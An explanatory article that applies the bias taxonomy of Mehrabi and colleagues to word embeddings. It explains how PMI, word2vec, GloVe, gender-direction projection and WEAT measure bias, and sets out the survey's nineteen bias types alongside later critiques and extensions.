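# Taxonomies of bias in machine learning and how they apply to word embeddings

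## Word embeddings, and how bias in them is measured

A word embedding is a table that gives each word a vector, a list of usually a few hundred numbers. A training algorithm computes the numbers from a large body of text, the corpus, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. For example, the vector for "physician" is close to the one for "doctor" and far from the one for "gravel". Programs that rank web pages, classify documents or judge the tone of a review have used ready-made tables of this kind to represent what words mean. Because the vectors are computed from what people have written, they also reflect patterns in how people write about women and men, or about ethnic groups, and those patterns can affect any program that uses the table.

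Taxonomies of bias classify the ways a machine-learning system can fail groups of people according to whether the fault arises in society, the data, the training algorithm, the evaluation or the system's use. Word embeddings are a good test case for such a taxonomy because they have few parts and most of the mathematics is known, but the sources of bias in them are hard to separate. For example, the finding that "nurse" lies closer to "she" than to "he" rests on a single number, to which the labour market, the choice of texts, the algorithm and the measuring method may all have contributed.

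Researchers developed the methods for measuring bias in word embeddings using word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014), which store one fixed vector per word. Around 2018, these began to be replaced by contextual embeddings, which represent a word with a new vector in each sentence where it occurs. Today's large language models compute contextual embeddings internally.

### From counts to vectors

Both methods rely on counting how often words appear near each other. A program goes through the corpus one word at a time and records the other words within a window around it, perhaps two or ten words on each side. The totals fill a co-occurrence matrix, which has a row for each word and a column for each context word. Each cell holds the number of times the two appeared together.

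Raw totals are a poor guide to association, since a frequent word turns up next to almost everything. In the English Wikipedia "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times, by the count of Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings*. A word with no leaning at all would still appear more often near "he". Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this by comparing the observed rate of co-occurrence with the rate that chance would produce:

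PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

Here P(w, c) is the share of all word–context pairs that consist of w and c, while P(w) and P(c) are the individual shares of w and c. PMI is zero when the two words occur together as often as expected by chance, positive when they occur together more often, and negative when they do so less often.

Take an invented corpus in which "nurse" occurs 40 times among the 10,000 words near "she" and 30 times among the 30,000 words near "he". The counts are close, but the rates are 0.4 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Subtracting one PMI from the other cancels the overall frequency of "nurse" and leaves the logarithm of the ratio between the rates:

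PMI(nurse, she) − PMI(nurse, he) = log (0.004 / 0.001) = log 4 ≈ 1.39

*On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2021) proposes using this difference itself as a measure of bias. In Wikipedia articles from 2014, with eight female and eight male words in place of the two pronouns, the paper found a value of 1.32 for "nurse", which means the word is about 3.7 times as likely to appear near the female words as near the male ones. The paper also provides an error estimate. For the invented corpus, the standard error is about √(1/40 + 1/30) = 0.24, so the 95 per cent interval for the fourfold ratio runs from roughly 2.5 to 6.4.

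Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, describe a cruder score, which is each gender's share of a word's co-occurrences with gendered terms. For "nurse", "she" accounts for 40 out of 70, or 57 per cent. This is not far above an even split, so the score nearly hides the pattern. The measured size of a bias therefore depends on the formula, even at the stage of counting co-occurrences.

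A full PMI matrix is unwieldy. The Wikipedia vocabulary that Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, used had 189,533 words, which makes about 36 billion cells, and for every pair that never occurs together the PMI is the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity. Embedding methods instead look for short vectors whose dot products approximate the values in a large matrix. (The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results.)

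*Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) introduced the best-known method, skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), which the word2vec software implements. Skip-gram training uses a word to predict its neighbours. Computing a probability for each neighbour would mean summing over the whole vocabulary at every step, so negative sampling instead predicts whether a pair of words came from the text. Each word has two vectors, one as the central word and one as context. For every pair that occurs in the text, the program draws k context words at random, then adjusts the vectors so that the dot product rises for the real pair and falls for the random ones. Mikolov and colleagues found that k between 5 and 20 works for small corpora and between 2 and 5 for large ones. They also discarded most occurrences of very common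 words before training. With their usual setting, a word that makes up one per cent of the text loses about 97 per cent of its occurrences.

Nothing in this procedure mentions PMI. Levy and Goldberg showed that PMI comes out of it all the same. For one word w and one context c, write x for the dot product of their vectors, #(w, c) for the number of times the pair occurs, #(w) and #(c) for the separate totals, and |D| for the number of all pairs. The part of the training objective that involves this pair is

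#(w, c) × log σ(x) + k × [#(w) × #(c) / |D|] × log σ(−x)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The first term rewards a large x for every real occurrence, and the second penalises it for every random draw that happens to produce the same pair. At the best value of x the two pulls balance:

#(w, c) × σ(−x) = k × [#(w) × #(c) / |D|] × σ(x)

Since σ(x)/σ(−x) equals e^x, taking logarithms gives

x = log [ #(w, c) × |D| / (#(w) × #(c)) ] − log k = PMI(w, c) − log k

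SGNS thus factorises a PMI matrix, shifted down by log k, into two thin tables of vectors without building the matrix. The shift is the same for every pair, so it cancels when pairs are compared. In the invented corpus, subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and taking the dot product with the context vector for "nurse" would give exactly log 4.

This result is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to take its best value independently of the others. A few hundred dimensions are too few for a vocabulary of a hundred thousand words or more. When the fit is imperfect, the objective weights errors on frequent pairs more heavily, so rare pairs are approximated less well. The derivation also assumes that the program draws random words in proportion to their frequency, but word2vec first makes the frequencies somewhat more even.

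GloVe, short for Global Vectors, works from the co-occurrence matrix directly. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, started from ratios like the one in the nurse example. In a corpus of 6 billion words, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as likely. For "water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither, the ratios are close to 1. To make differences between vectors encode such ratios, they minimise the loss

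J = Σ f(Xᵢⱼ) × (wᵢ · uⱼ + bᵢ + dⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

The sum runs over all pairs of words i and j. Xᵢⱼ is their co-occurrence count, wᵢ is a word vector, uⱼ is a context vector, and bᵢ and dⱼ are single numbers attached to words i and j. In the GloVe experiments, a context word ten words away counted one tenth as much as an adjacent one. The weight f(X) equals (X/100)^¾ for counts below 100 and 1 otherwise. This keeps rare, noisy pairs from dominating and gives pairs that never co-occur zero weight.

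The numbers bᵢ and dⱼ can adjust for how common each word is, as dividing by P(w) and P(c) does in PMI. If the values for "she" and "he" were the logarithms of 10,000 and 30,000, the invented corpus would give log 4 here too, but minimizing the loss does not guarantee these values.

Most bias tests compare word vectors with other word vectors and leave the context vectors aside. The usual yardstick is cosine similarity:

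cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| × |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Two words score high when they appear in similar contexts, whether or not they often appear together. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) gives a reason this is useful. Writers tend not to state what readers already expect, so "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", and counting the phrases would suggest that nursing is a male occupation. In the embedding, however, "nurse" is closer to "female". The drawback, as Valentini and colleagues pointed out in 2021, is that cosine similarity does not show whether an association comes from words that appear side by side or from a longer chain of shared contexts.

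### The embedding pipeline

Six stages lead from the world to a program's output: society, corpus, training algorithm, vectors, bias test and application. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2019) treats the middle of this pipeline as a chain of functions. The corpus determines the co-occurrence matrix, which is the sum of the individual documents' matrices. The matrix determines the vectors, and the vectors determine the value of a bias metric. Removing a document therefore changes the measured bias, usually by very little.

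A bias test and an application both start from the embedding's vectors, and either can be run without the other. A company can build a product on an embedding that no one has tested, and many did. Brunet and colleagues note that embeddings were in broad industrial use before anyone discovered their stereotypes.

Two studies supplied the standard measures, both using existing embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues defined a gender direction in the vector space. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (*Science*, 2017). Their 2016 preprint, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, which lists the first author as Caliskan-Islam, describes the method in full.

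| Stage | Bolukbasi and colleagues | Caliskan-Islam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Society | The world of news reporting | People who write on the web, perhaps disproportionately American |
| Corpus | Google News articles | A web crawl of 840 billion words |
| Training algorithm | word2vec | GloVe |
| Vectors | 3 million words and phrases, 300 dimensions | 2.2 million words, 300 dimensions |
| Bias test | Projection on a gender direction; analogies | WEAT |
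| Application | None tested; an imagined search engine | None tested; an imagined scorer of film reviews |

Bolukbasi and colleagues imagined a search for computer science doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory pages differ only in the students' names. A search engine that used the embedding might rank John's page above Mary's because the vectors for computing terms lie closer to male names. This example shows a plausible way the embedding could cause harm, but it is not a measurement of a search engine.

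### What "bias" means

The word "bias" has several technical meanings, and all of them apply to embeddings. Programmers call the numbers bᵢ and dⱼ in the GloVe loss "bias terms". These are constants that shift a fitted value up or down, and they have nothing to do with prejudice. Statisticians use the word in a related way to mean a systematic error, such as an estimate that is too high on average or a sample that over-represents part of a population.

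Inductive bias is a learner's preference for some solutions over others. Hellström and colleagues explain that every learner needs such a preference because infinitely many functions fit any finite set of data perfectly, and most of them merely memorise it. A learner that favoured none would have no basis for handling a new case. Hellström and colleagues trace this use of "bias" to a 1980 paper by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. For an embedding, the inductive bias includes the decision to describe every word with 300 numbers and to let dot products represent association. Without some such restriction, the result would be a copy of the co-occurrence table.

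In public debate and most fairness research, "bias" means an association or outcome that harms a group of people. Hellström and colleagues propose the term "model bias" for what an observer finds in a finished system, to distinguish it from faults earlier in the process that may have caused it. Trying to reduce one kind of bias can increase another. For example, a developer might try to reduce harmful bias by forcing a classifier to make errors at the same rate for women and men. This constraint adds inductive bias because it narrows the set of functions the learner may choose from.

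A further difficulty is that useful and harmful associations have the same form in an embedding. An embedding that did not connect "queen" with women would be defective. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues therefore use "bias" neutrally, for any regularity that a system picks up from data, and reserve "prejudice" for biases that do harm. Because prejudice in this sense can be identified only by its consequences, they conclude that no algorithm can remove it without the judgement of someone who knows the society in question. Bolukbasi and colleagues also rely on human judgement, rather than on the vectors, to sort the vocabulary. They accept a lean towards one gender as correct for words such as "brother" and "businesswoman", which have gender in their definitions, but count any lean as bias for words such as "nurse" and "programmer", which do not.

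In a 2017 keynote on the harm bias causes, Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford contrasted the statistical sense of "bias" with the unequal effects of machine learning on different populations, and divided those effects into two kinds, according to Gizmodo. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) gives the definitions that language researchers now commonly use. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) lists stereotyping, under-representation, denigration and poor accuracy in recognition tasks among the forms of representational harm.

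Bias tests on embeddings measure stereotyping, but the papers that report them often justify the work by citing other harms. Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on bias in language systems, 54 of them about embeddings, and found that 30 named allocational harms as a motive while only four proposed a technique to measure or reduce such harms. Papers about embeddings were especially likely to cite a downstream effect they had not measured, typically on the filtering of job applications. Blodgett and colleagues consider this justification unnecessary because they see stereotypes as harmful in their own right. A high test score is evidence about how the vectors represent a group, but it doesn't show whether anyone will lose a job as a result, because that depends on an application the test doesn't examine.

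### Projection on a gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues based their measure on the observation that differences between word vectors encode relations. The vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman" is roughly the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen", so there should be a direction in the space that corresponds to gender. A single pair of words gives an unreliable estimate of this direction because words can have other meanings. "Man" is also a verb and an exclamation, and "grandfather" can mean to exempt someone from a new rule. So they took ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. They ran a principal component analysis on the ten differences to find the direction along which they vary most. This direction accounted for most of the variation, far more than the top direction did for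 random vectors. Scaled to length 1, it is the gender direction g.

The bias of a single word is its projection on g, which for vectors of length 1 is the same as the cosine between the two. The sign shows which gender the word leans towards and the size shows how far. For an embedding as a whole they average over a set N of words that ought to be neutral:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

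The exponent c sets how strictly the measure treats small leanings, and c = 1 gives a plain average. That average was 0.08 for 327 occupation words in the Google News embedding, which Bolukbasi and colleagues took as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. But two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.05, so the typical occupation is only modestly more gendered than chance would produce. The extremes are more informative. On the simpler axis from "she" to "he", the occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those furthest towards "he" were maestro, skipper and protege. Positions on that axis had a rank correlation of 0.51 with American crowd workers' judgements of which occupations carry a gender stereotype.

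A projection measures only what lies along g. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this direct bias and distinguished it from indirect bias, which appears in the similarity between two words that are both supposed to be neutral. "Receptionist" lies closer to "softball" than to "football", apparently because both "receptionist" and "softball" have female associations. They estimated the effect by deleting the gender component from both vectors and measuring how much of the similarity disappeared, which was 67 per cent for "receptionist" and "softball". To debias an embedding, they proposed deleting the gender component from every neutral word.

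The study became famous for a finding that uses neither formula. To complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to x", the standard method takes the vector for "computer programmer", subtracts "man", adds "woman" and returns the nearest word. The answer was "homemaker". Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, later showed how much this result depends on the software. The standard code excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers, so it could not have returned "computer programmer" even if the vectors had been neutral. When Nissim and colleagues removed this restriction, the answer became "computer programmer". The answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to x" likewise changed from "gynecologist" to "doctor".

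Bolukbasi and colleagues also had a program generate analogies for the pair she–he, and had ten crowd workers judge each of 150 analogies. At least five of the ten judged that 29 of the analogies reflected a gender stereotype, such as sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon, and that 72 were appropriate, such as queen–king. This is better evidence than one striking example, since no one picked the occupations in advance. But the formula that generated the analogies also cannot return the same word on both sides, so it had to produce some contrast for each pair. Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings contain human biases, but doubt that analogies are the right tool to show it. Their objection does not apply to projection, which gives every word a score and can give a neutral word a score of zero.

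### The Word Embedding Association Test

WEAT adapts the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words into paired categories as fast as they can. Quicker responses to one pairing, such as flowers with pleasant words, indicate that the person associates the two. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues replaced reaction time with cosine similarity.

The test needs four lists of seed words, the words that stand for groups and concepts. Two lists of equal length, X and Y, hold the targets, for example science words and arts words. Two more, A and B, hold the attributes, for example male words and female words. Each target word w gets an association score, its average cosine with the words in A minus its average cosine with the words in B:

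s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) over A − mean cos(w, b) over B

The effect size compares the two target lists and divides by the spread of all the scores:

effect size = [mean s over X − mean s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Suppose that two science words have association scores of 0.10 and 0.06, where positive means male, and two arts words have scores of −0.04 and −0.08. The means are 0.08 and −0.06, so the difference is 0.14. The mean of all four scores is 0.01, and their deviations from it are 0.09, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.09. The squares of these deviations add up to 0.0212. Dividing by three, one less than the number of words, and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of 0.084. The effect size is 0.14/0.084, or about 1.67.

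Dividing by four instead, which gives the population standard deviation, would make the effect size 1.92. The preprint's stated maximum of 2.0 is correct for the population version, but Brunet and colleagues specify the sample version, which cannot exceed 1.73 with four words. Comparing effect sizes across papers therefore requires knowing which formula each paper used, though the difference between the two shrinks with longer word lists.

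A permutation test gives a p-value by dividing the target words into two equal lists in every possible way and calculating how often these lists differ by more than the real ones. Eight words in each list allow 12,870 arrangements. The four words in the example allow only six, too few to rule out chance. Because the test treats words as the subjects of the experiment, the p-value concerns the choice of words and does not measure how opinion varies among the people who wrote the corpus.

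Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested eight science words (among them "physics", "NASA" and "Einstein") and eight arts words (among them "poetry", "Shakespeare" and "dance") against eight attribute words for each gender. Male words were associated with science and female words with the arts, with an effect size of 1.24 and a p-value of about 0.01. To check the method on a familiar and harmless association, they also tested flowers and insects against pleasant and unpleasant words, and measured an effect size of 1.50. Because the harmless association had the larger effect size, effect size cannot be used to rank associations by harm.

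The effect size measures how cleanly the two lists separate, not how large the difference between them is. Multiplying or dividing all four scores in the worked example by ten leaves it at 1.67, because the standard deviation changes in proportion to the difference. A projection on the gender direction preserves the size of the association and gives a value for each word, but it depends on the pairs that define the direction, just as WEAT depends on its four lists. Cosine-based scores of this kind also respond to word frequency, as Valentini and colleagues found in 2023 when they measured gender bias in a corpus whose words they had shuffled at random.

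## The bias types listed by Mehrabi and colleagues

A bias score does not show which stage of the pipeline the bias came from. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*, by Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, provides a much-cited list of possible sources. It appeared online in 2019 and in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2021. The survey covers all kinds of machine learning, from face recognition to software for courts, and its final version defines 19 types of bias.

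### A loop of data, algorithm and users

The list is based on a loop in which data train an algorithm, the algorithm's output influences users, and the users' behaviour produces new data. Mehrabi and colleagues illustrate this with a search engine. Users mostly click the top results and give little attention to those further down. The engine records the clicks and uses them to decide what to show next, so the top results become more popular because of their position.

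Suppose two pages answer a query equally well, and 80 of every 100 users click whichever is listed first. After 100 users, the log will show 80 clicks for the first page and 20 for the other, and an engine that ranks by clicks will keep the first page on top for the next 100. Anyone who looked only at the log would conclude that users prefer that page.

Earlier schemes placed each type of bias under either data or user interaction alone. Mehrabi and colleagues considered this misleading because data, algorithms and users affect one another in a feedback loop. They instead grouped the types by the three links in that loop: data to algorithm, algorithm to user, and user to data.

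For word embeddings, the loop is slow and may not close at all. The journalists who wrote the articles in the Google News corpus were not users of the embedding trained on it, so the loop closes only if an application's output becomes part of a later corpus. Machine translation could close it this way. Mehrabi and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Prates and colleagues, who used Google Translate to translate sentences about occupations from gender-neutral languages, such as Hungarian, into English. The translations favoured men for jobs in science and technology. If someone publishes a translated sentence about a male engineer online, it may end up in a later corpus, but the study did not track what happened to the translations.

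### Nineteen types on three arrows

Fourteen of the 19 types come from four earlier works: five from Suresh and Guttag's framework of bias sources, five from a catalogue of data biases by Olteanu and colleagues, three from Baeza-Yates's work on bias on the web, and one from a 1996 paper by Friedman and Nissenbaum. These works had different purposes, which helps explain why some types overlap. The right-hand column below applies the definitions to embeddings, which Mehrabi and colleagues did not do.

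| Type | Definition | Does it apply to word embeddings? |
|---|---|---|
| **Data to algorithm** | | |
| Measurement bias | The chosen features, or the way of measuring them, are a poor proxy for what is meant | Yes: co-occurrence in text stands in for what people think or do |
| Omitted variable bias | The model leaves out an important variable | Partly: an analyst who ignores word frequency can misread a score |
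| Representation bias | The sample lacks the diversity of the population | Yes: a corpus contains more text from some groups and places than from others |
| Aggregation bias | Patterns in the whole population lead to false conclusions about its members or subgroups | Yes: one vector per word merges different senses, genres and communities |
| Sampling bias | Non-random sampling of subgroups produces trends that may not hold for a new population | Yes, but it is hard to tell from representation bias |
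| Longitudinal data fallacy | An analyst treats a mixture of cohorts at one moment as if it showed change over time | Partly: only in comparisons of embeddings from different periods |
| Linking bias | Connections in a network misrepresent how its users behave | Hardly: training uses neighbouring words, not links between people |
| **Algorithm to user** | | |
| Algorithmic bias | The algorithm adds a bias that the input data do not contain | Yes: the training method may create associations that the text lacks |
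| User interaction bias, including presentation and ranking bias | The interface and the users' own habits skew what users do | Hardly: nobody clicks on a table of vectors, though people click on the results of a search engine that uses one |
| Popularity bias | Popular items get more exposure, whatever their quality | Hardly: common words do influence training more, but no one is recommending them |
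| Emergent bias | The population, its values or its knowledge change after the design is complete | Yes: the vectors stay the same while the language changes |
| Evaluation bias | The benchmark is inappropriate or disproportionate | Yes: the seed words and the formula affect the score |
| **User to data** | | |
| Historical bias | A bias already in the world enters the data even if sampling and feature selection are perfect | Yes: accurate text about an unequal society contains unequal associations |
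| Population bias | A platform's users differ from the target population | Yes, for a corpus from one website or one kind of site |
| Self-selection bias | The subjects of a study select themselves | Yes: people choose whether to write for the web |
| Social bias | Other people's actions affect our judgement | Hardly: it may colour the reviews in a corpus, but it is a small part of how language is used |
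| Behavioural bias | Users behave differently across platforms, contexts or datasets | Partly: the same person writes differently in a forum and in a report |
| Temporal bias | Populations and behaviour differ over time | Yes: a corpus reflects the years it covers |
| Content production bias | Users differ in the structure, vocabulary, meaning and grammar of what they write | Yes: a vector averages over these differences |

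Several of these types can describe the same fact. For example, if Americans wrote more than their share of the text in a web crawl, the crawl lacks the diversity of English speakers (representation bias), its pages are not a random draw (sampling bias), people who publish online differ from people who do not (population bias), and the writers volunteered (self-selection bias). Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge some of this overlap. They call sampling bias "similar to representation bias" and self-selection bias a subtype of sampling bias. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, 2023) treats sampling and representation bias as one. Its example is a public collection of litter photographs from which a careless analyst might conclude that Britain has more litter than India, because the app was at first available only in English and most of the photographs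 came from Britain.

Knowing who did the selecting is still useful, because the compilers of a corpus can crawl other sites but cannot include text that people never wrote.

The survey illustrates measurement bias with COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS counts previous arrests, including those of friends and family, as signs of risk. Police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, so an arrest is a worse proxy for crime there. Text is also an uneven proxy for reality. The phrase "male nurse" is more common than "female nurse", though most nurses are women.

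Aggregation bias includes Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within the subgroups. Mehrabi and colleagues cite graduate admissions at Berkeley, where a smaller share of women than of men got in overall. Within departments women did as well as men or slightly better, but they had tended to apply to departments that admitted few people of either gender. The same can happen to a word. Here are invented counts of how often "engineer" is among the words near each pronoun:

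| Texts | Near "she" | Near "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Trade journals | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) | 90 of 9,000 (1.0%) |
| Novels | 18 of 9,000 (0.2%) | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Both together | 30 of 10,000 (0.3%) | 91 of 10,000 (0.91%) |

In each genre, "engineer" is more likely to appear near "she" than near "he". In the combined corpus it is about three times as likely to appear near "he", because trade journals mention both men and engineers more often. An embedding trained on the combined corpus reflects only the bottom row. That row correctly describes the corpus, but it is misleading as evidence of how writers in either genre portray engineers. The pattern depends on sampling as well as aggregation, because a different mix of journals and novels would change the result.

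For embeddings, the most important distinction is between historical and algorithmic bias. If "nurse" lies close to "she" because most nurses are women and the corpus reflects this accurately, the bias is historical. It is algorithmic if training creates the association when the text doesn't contain it. Valentini and colleagues measured gender bias in a corpus of randomly shuffled words. Shuffling removes the associations between words, so this bias cannot be historical and must come from the training or the test.

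Between these two lies amplification, in which an algorithm enlarges a pattern that is already in the data. Mehrabi and colleagues report a striking case from image labelling. Men were 33 per cent of the people cooking in the training images, but a model trained on them filled the role with a man only 16 per cent of the time. The survey discusses amplification at length, yet none of its 19 definitions covers it. Historical bias stops at the data, and algorithmic bias by definition is not in the data at all. (Suresh and Guttag's term "learning bias" fills this gap.)

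### The early version

The survey has circulated in two forms. In the early one, Mehrabi and colleagues gave a flat list of 23 types under the heading "Bias in data". This was an awkward place for algorithmic bias, which their definition excludes from the data. A diagram already placed the types on the arrows of the loop, but the list did not follow it. For the final version they arranged the text by arrow and cut the diagram down to six examples. They also made Simpson's paradox a subtype of aggregation bias and dropped three types altogether:

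- Cause-effect bias is the mistake of treating a correlation as a cause.
- Observer bias arises when researchers project their expectations onto their work, for example by picking the statistics that favour it.
- Funding bias arises when researchers report results that suit whoever pays for the study.

All three came from an online introduction to statistical bias, and all three concern the people who do the research. The loop doesn't include researchers, so dropping these types made the scheme tidier, but it also removed a kind of bias that matters for word embeddings. A researcher who chooses the seed words for a test, or picks one memorable analogy out of many, can influence the result even when the corpus and the training have no faults. Evaluation bias is the only type in the final list that comes close to covering this, and it is defined in terms of benchmarks.

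### What the arrows show

The final version places some biases oddly. It puts historical bias on the arrow from user to data, on the grounds that users generate much of the data and pass on their own biases. This fits a corpus fairly well, since people write their stereotypes into text. It fits the survey's own example less well, a 2018 image search about chief executives that returned few women. Women led only 5 per cent of Fortune 500 companies at the time, and the search engine's users were not responsible for that. The loop has no component for society, so a bias that begins there has to be placed on one of the three arrows.

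Mehrabi and colleagues place evaluation bias on the arrow from algorithm to user. Their examples are IJB-A and Adience, two collections of photographs for testing face recognition. Light-skinned people make up 79.6 per cent of IJB-A and 86.2 per cent of Adience, so a system that often fails on darker faces can still get a good score on them. That fault is in the test data and exists before any user sees the system. They later use the same two collections to illustrate bias in data.

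Algorithmic bias is on this arrow too, although any bias that training adds to an embedding is present as soon as training ends, even if nobody ever uses the embedding. This seems to be because the arrows show where a bias has its effect. Mehrabi and colleagues write that they put each type where they thought it was "most effective", and both a biased algorithm and a lenient test affect users. But a developer who wants to repair an embedding needs to know where the bias began, and the arrows don't show this.

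Mehrabi and colleagues warn that the definitions are intertwined and ask readers to consider how the types affect one another. This accounts for overlap where one bias causes another, but not where two definitions describe the same fault. Ranking bias, for example, causes other biases by producing skewed clicks, which produce skewed data. But the survey also lists fitting a regression to the data as a whole, instead of considering subgroups, among the design choices that lead to algorithmic bias. It describes aggregation bias the same way, yet places it on a different arrow.

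The warning also matters less for embeddings than for search engines. A search engine keeps learning from its users, so its data and algorithm change together. With an embedding, the corpus is complete before training starts, and the vectors are complete before testing. It therefore makes sense to ask what bias each stage added to a given embedding, even if earlier software influenced some of the text.

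The survey is also unclear about what counts as bias. Mehrabi and colleagues suggest using "bias" for unfairness that comes from data collection, sampling and measurement, and "discrimination" for unfairness that comes from human prejudice and stereotyping, though they concede that bias can mean both. Under this distinction, a stereotype in a news article would count as discrimination, but in their list it would be historical bias.

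### The survey's passage on word embeddings

The survey's discussion of word embeddings focuses on attempts to remove bias. Mehrabi and colleagues begin with the analogy between "computer programmer" and "homemaker" and describe how Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove gender from the vectors. They then cover a gender-neutral version of GloVe, a critique of such methods, Brunet and colleagues' search for the documents responsible for the bias, and a study of ELMo, an early contextual model. They do not assign the bias in any of these cases to one of their 19 types.

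Mehrabi and colleagues come closest to naming a cause when they discuss ELMo. Its training corpus mentioned men nearly three times as often as women, and they write that this "automatically" leads to gender bias. This sounds like representation bias, but "automatically" is too strong, at least for vectors that fit PMI. Comparing PMI values cancels such an imbalance, as in the invented corpus for "nurse". A shortage of text about women makes estimates for female words less certain and can distort cosine scores through word frequency, but it does not by itself associate nurses with women and engineers with men.

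A table of methods elsewhere in the survey sorts two of the embedding studies by stage. Mehrabi and colleagues list the work of Brunet and colleagues as pre-processing because it changes the corpus, and that of Bolukbasi and colleagues as post-processing because it changes finished vectors. These labels show where each group intervened, but the bias could have come from the same place in both cases.

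Mehrabi and colleagues return to embeddings when they discuss coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. They report three sources of gender bias in this task: the training data, unbalanced lists of gendered words, and "resource bias", which means that the system uses biased embeddings. Resource bias is not among the 19 types. The term makes sense for someone building a coreference system, who treats the embedding as one more input, but it doesn't cover how the embedding became biased.

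### Criticisms and extensions

Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, count the survey among reviews that are "not systematic or comprehensive". They ran a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words they share, on the abstracts of 6,520 articles about bias. It produced 18 topics, which they sorted into four themes: algorithms, applications, data, and social and ethical questions. They also found that some researchers use "bias" to mean a statistical setting to be tuned rather than a fault. The abstracts are a fairer sample of the field than a list from a few earlier papers. But a topic model shows what researchers write about, and many articles may discuss a bias whose source nobody has traced.

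*Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) raises a more basic objection to a division close to the one behind the loop. It argues that sorting bias into biased data, biased people and biased algorithms is too coarse, and confuses where in a system a bias occurs with who is responsible for it. With embeddings, these often differ. The bias may come from the corpus, while the responsibility lies with a company that put a ready-made table into a product without testing it.

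Other researchers have kept the loop and refined it. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, distinguish five loops according to what a system's decisions change:

| What the decisions change | Type of bias affected |
|---|---|
| Who comes to the system | Representation bias |
| Which cases enter the data for retraining | Representation bias |
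| What people are actually like | Historical bias |
| What the system records about people | Measurement bias |
| The outcome, before anyone observes it | Measurement bias |

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) repeats this mapping. It separates two routes that would be combined in a single arrow from user to data. If a biased translation goes straight into the next corpus, it changes the mix of texts, which is a matter of representation. If people read such translations, start to think of engineers as men and write accordingly, the system has changed society, and the bias in the next corpus is historical.

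Pagan and colleagues also found that feedback can reduce bias as well as increase it. In one simulation of a recommender system, users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to join the larger group. One group shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89. In another simulation, the system began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Data from new clicks had almost eliminated the error after 50,000 steps. These results come from simple models with chosen starting values, but they show that both outcomes are possible.

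Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski extended the list to more than forty sources and arranged them by the stages of a research project, from reading the literature to publication. They added a "user to user" arrow for researchers who mislead one another and a "data to user" arrow for analysts who misread their data, for instance by taking a correlation for a cause. These restore kinds of error that Mehrabi and colleagues had dropped. However, Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski define bias more narrowly. They count only systematic errors, so a real difference between groups is not a bias, however unfair it may be. By that definition, an embedding that correctly reflected the share of women in nursing would not be biased, although historical bias is defined to cover such a case. Yet they also list stereotypes in text corpora as a bias.

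Much recent work uses only part of the list. *Faces of Fairness* (2025), on facial expression recognition, credits Mehrabi and colleagues with five types of bias that they took from Suresh and Guttag: historical, representation, measurement, aggregation and evaluation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also builds mainly on Suresh and Guttag, with Mehrabi and colleagues in support. It arranges nine sources of bias in a loop and gives the information each one corrupts and a control for it, which makes the scheme more practical than a list of definitions.

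Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, reduced the types to three groups. Of 95 studies, 64 dealt with model bias, 34 with data bias and 13 with user bias, and some dealt with more than one. Their user bias comes from the people who plan and design the software, whereas Mehrabi and colleagues use "users" to mean the people who click and write.

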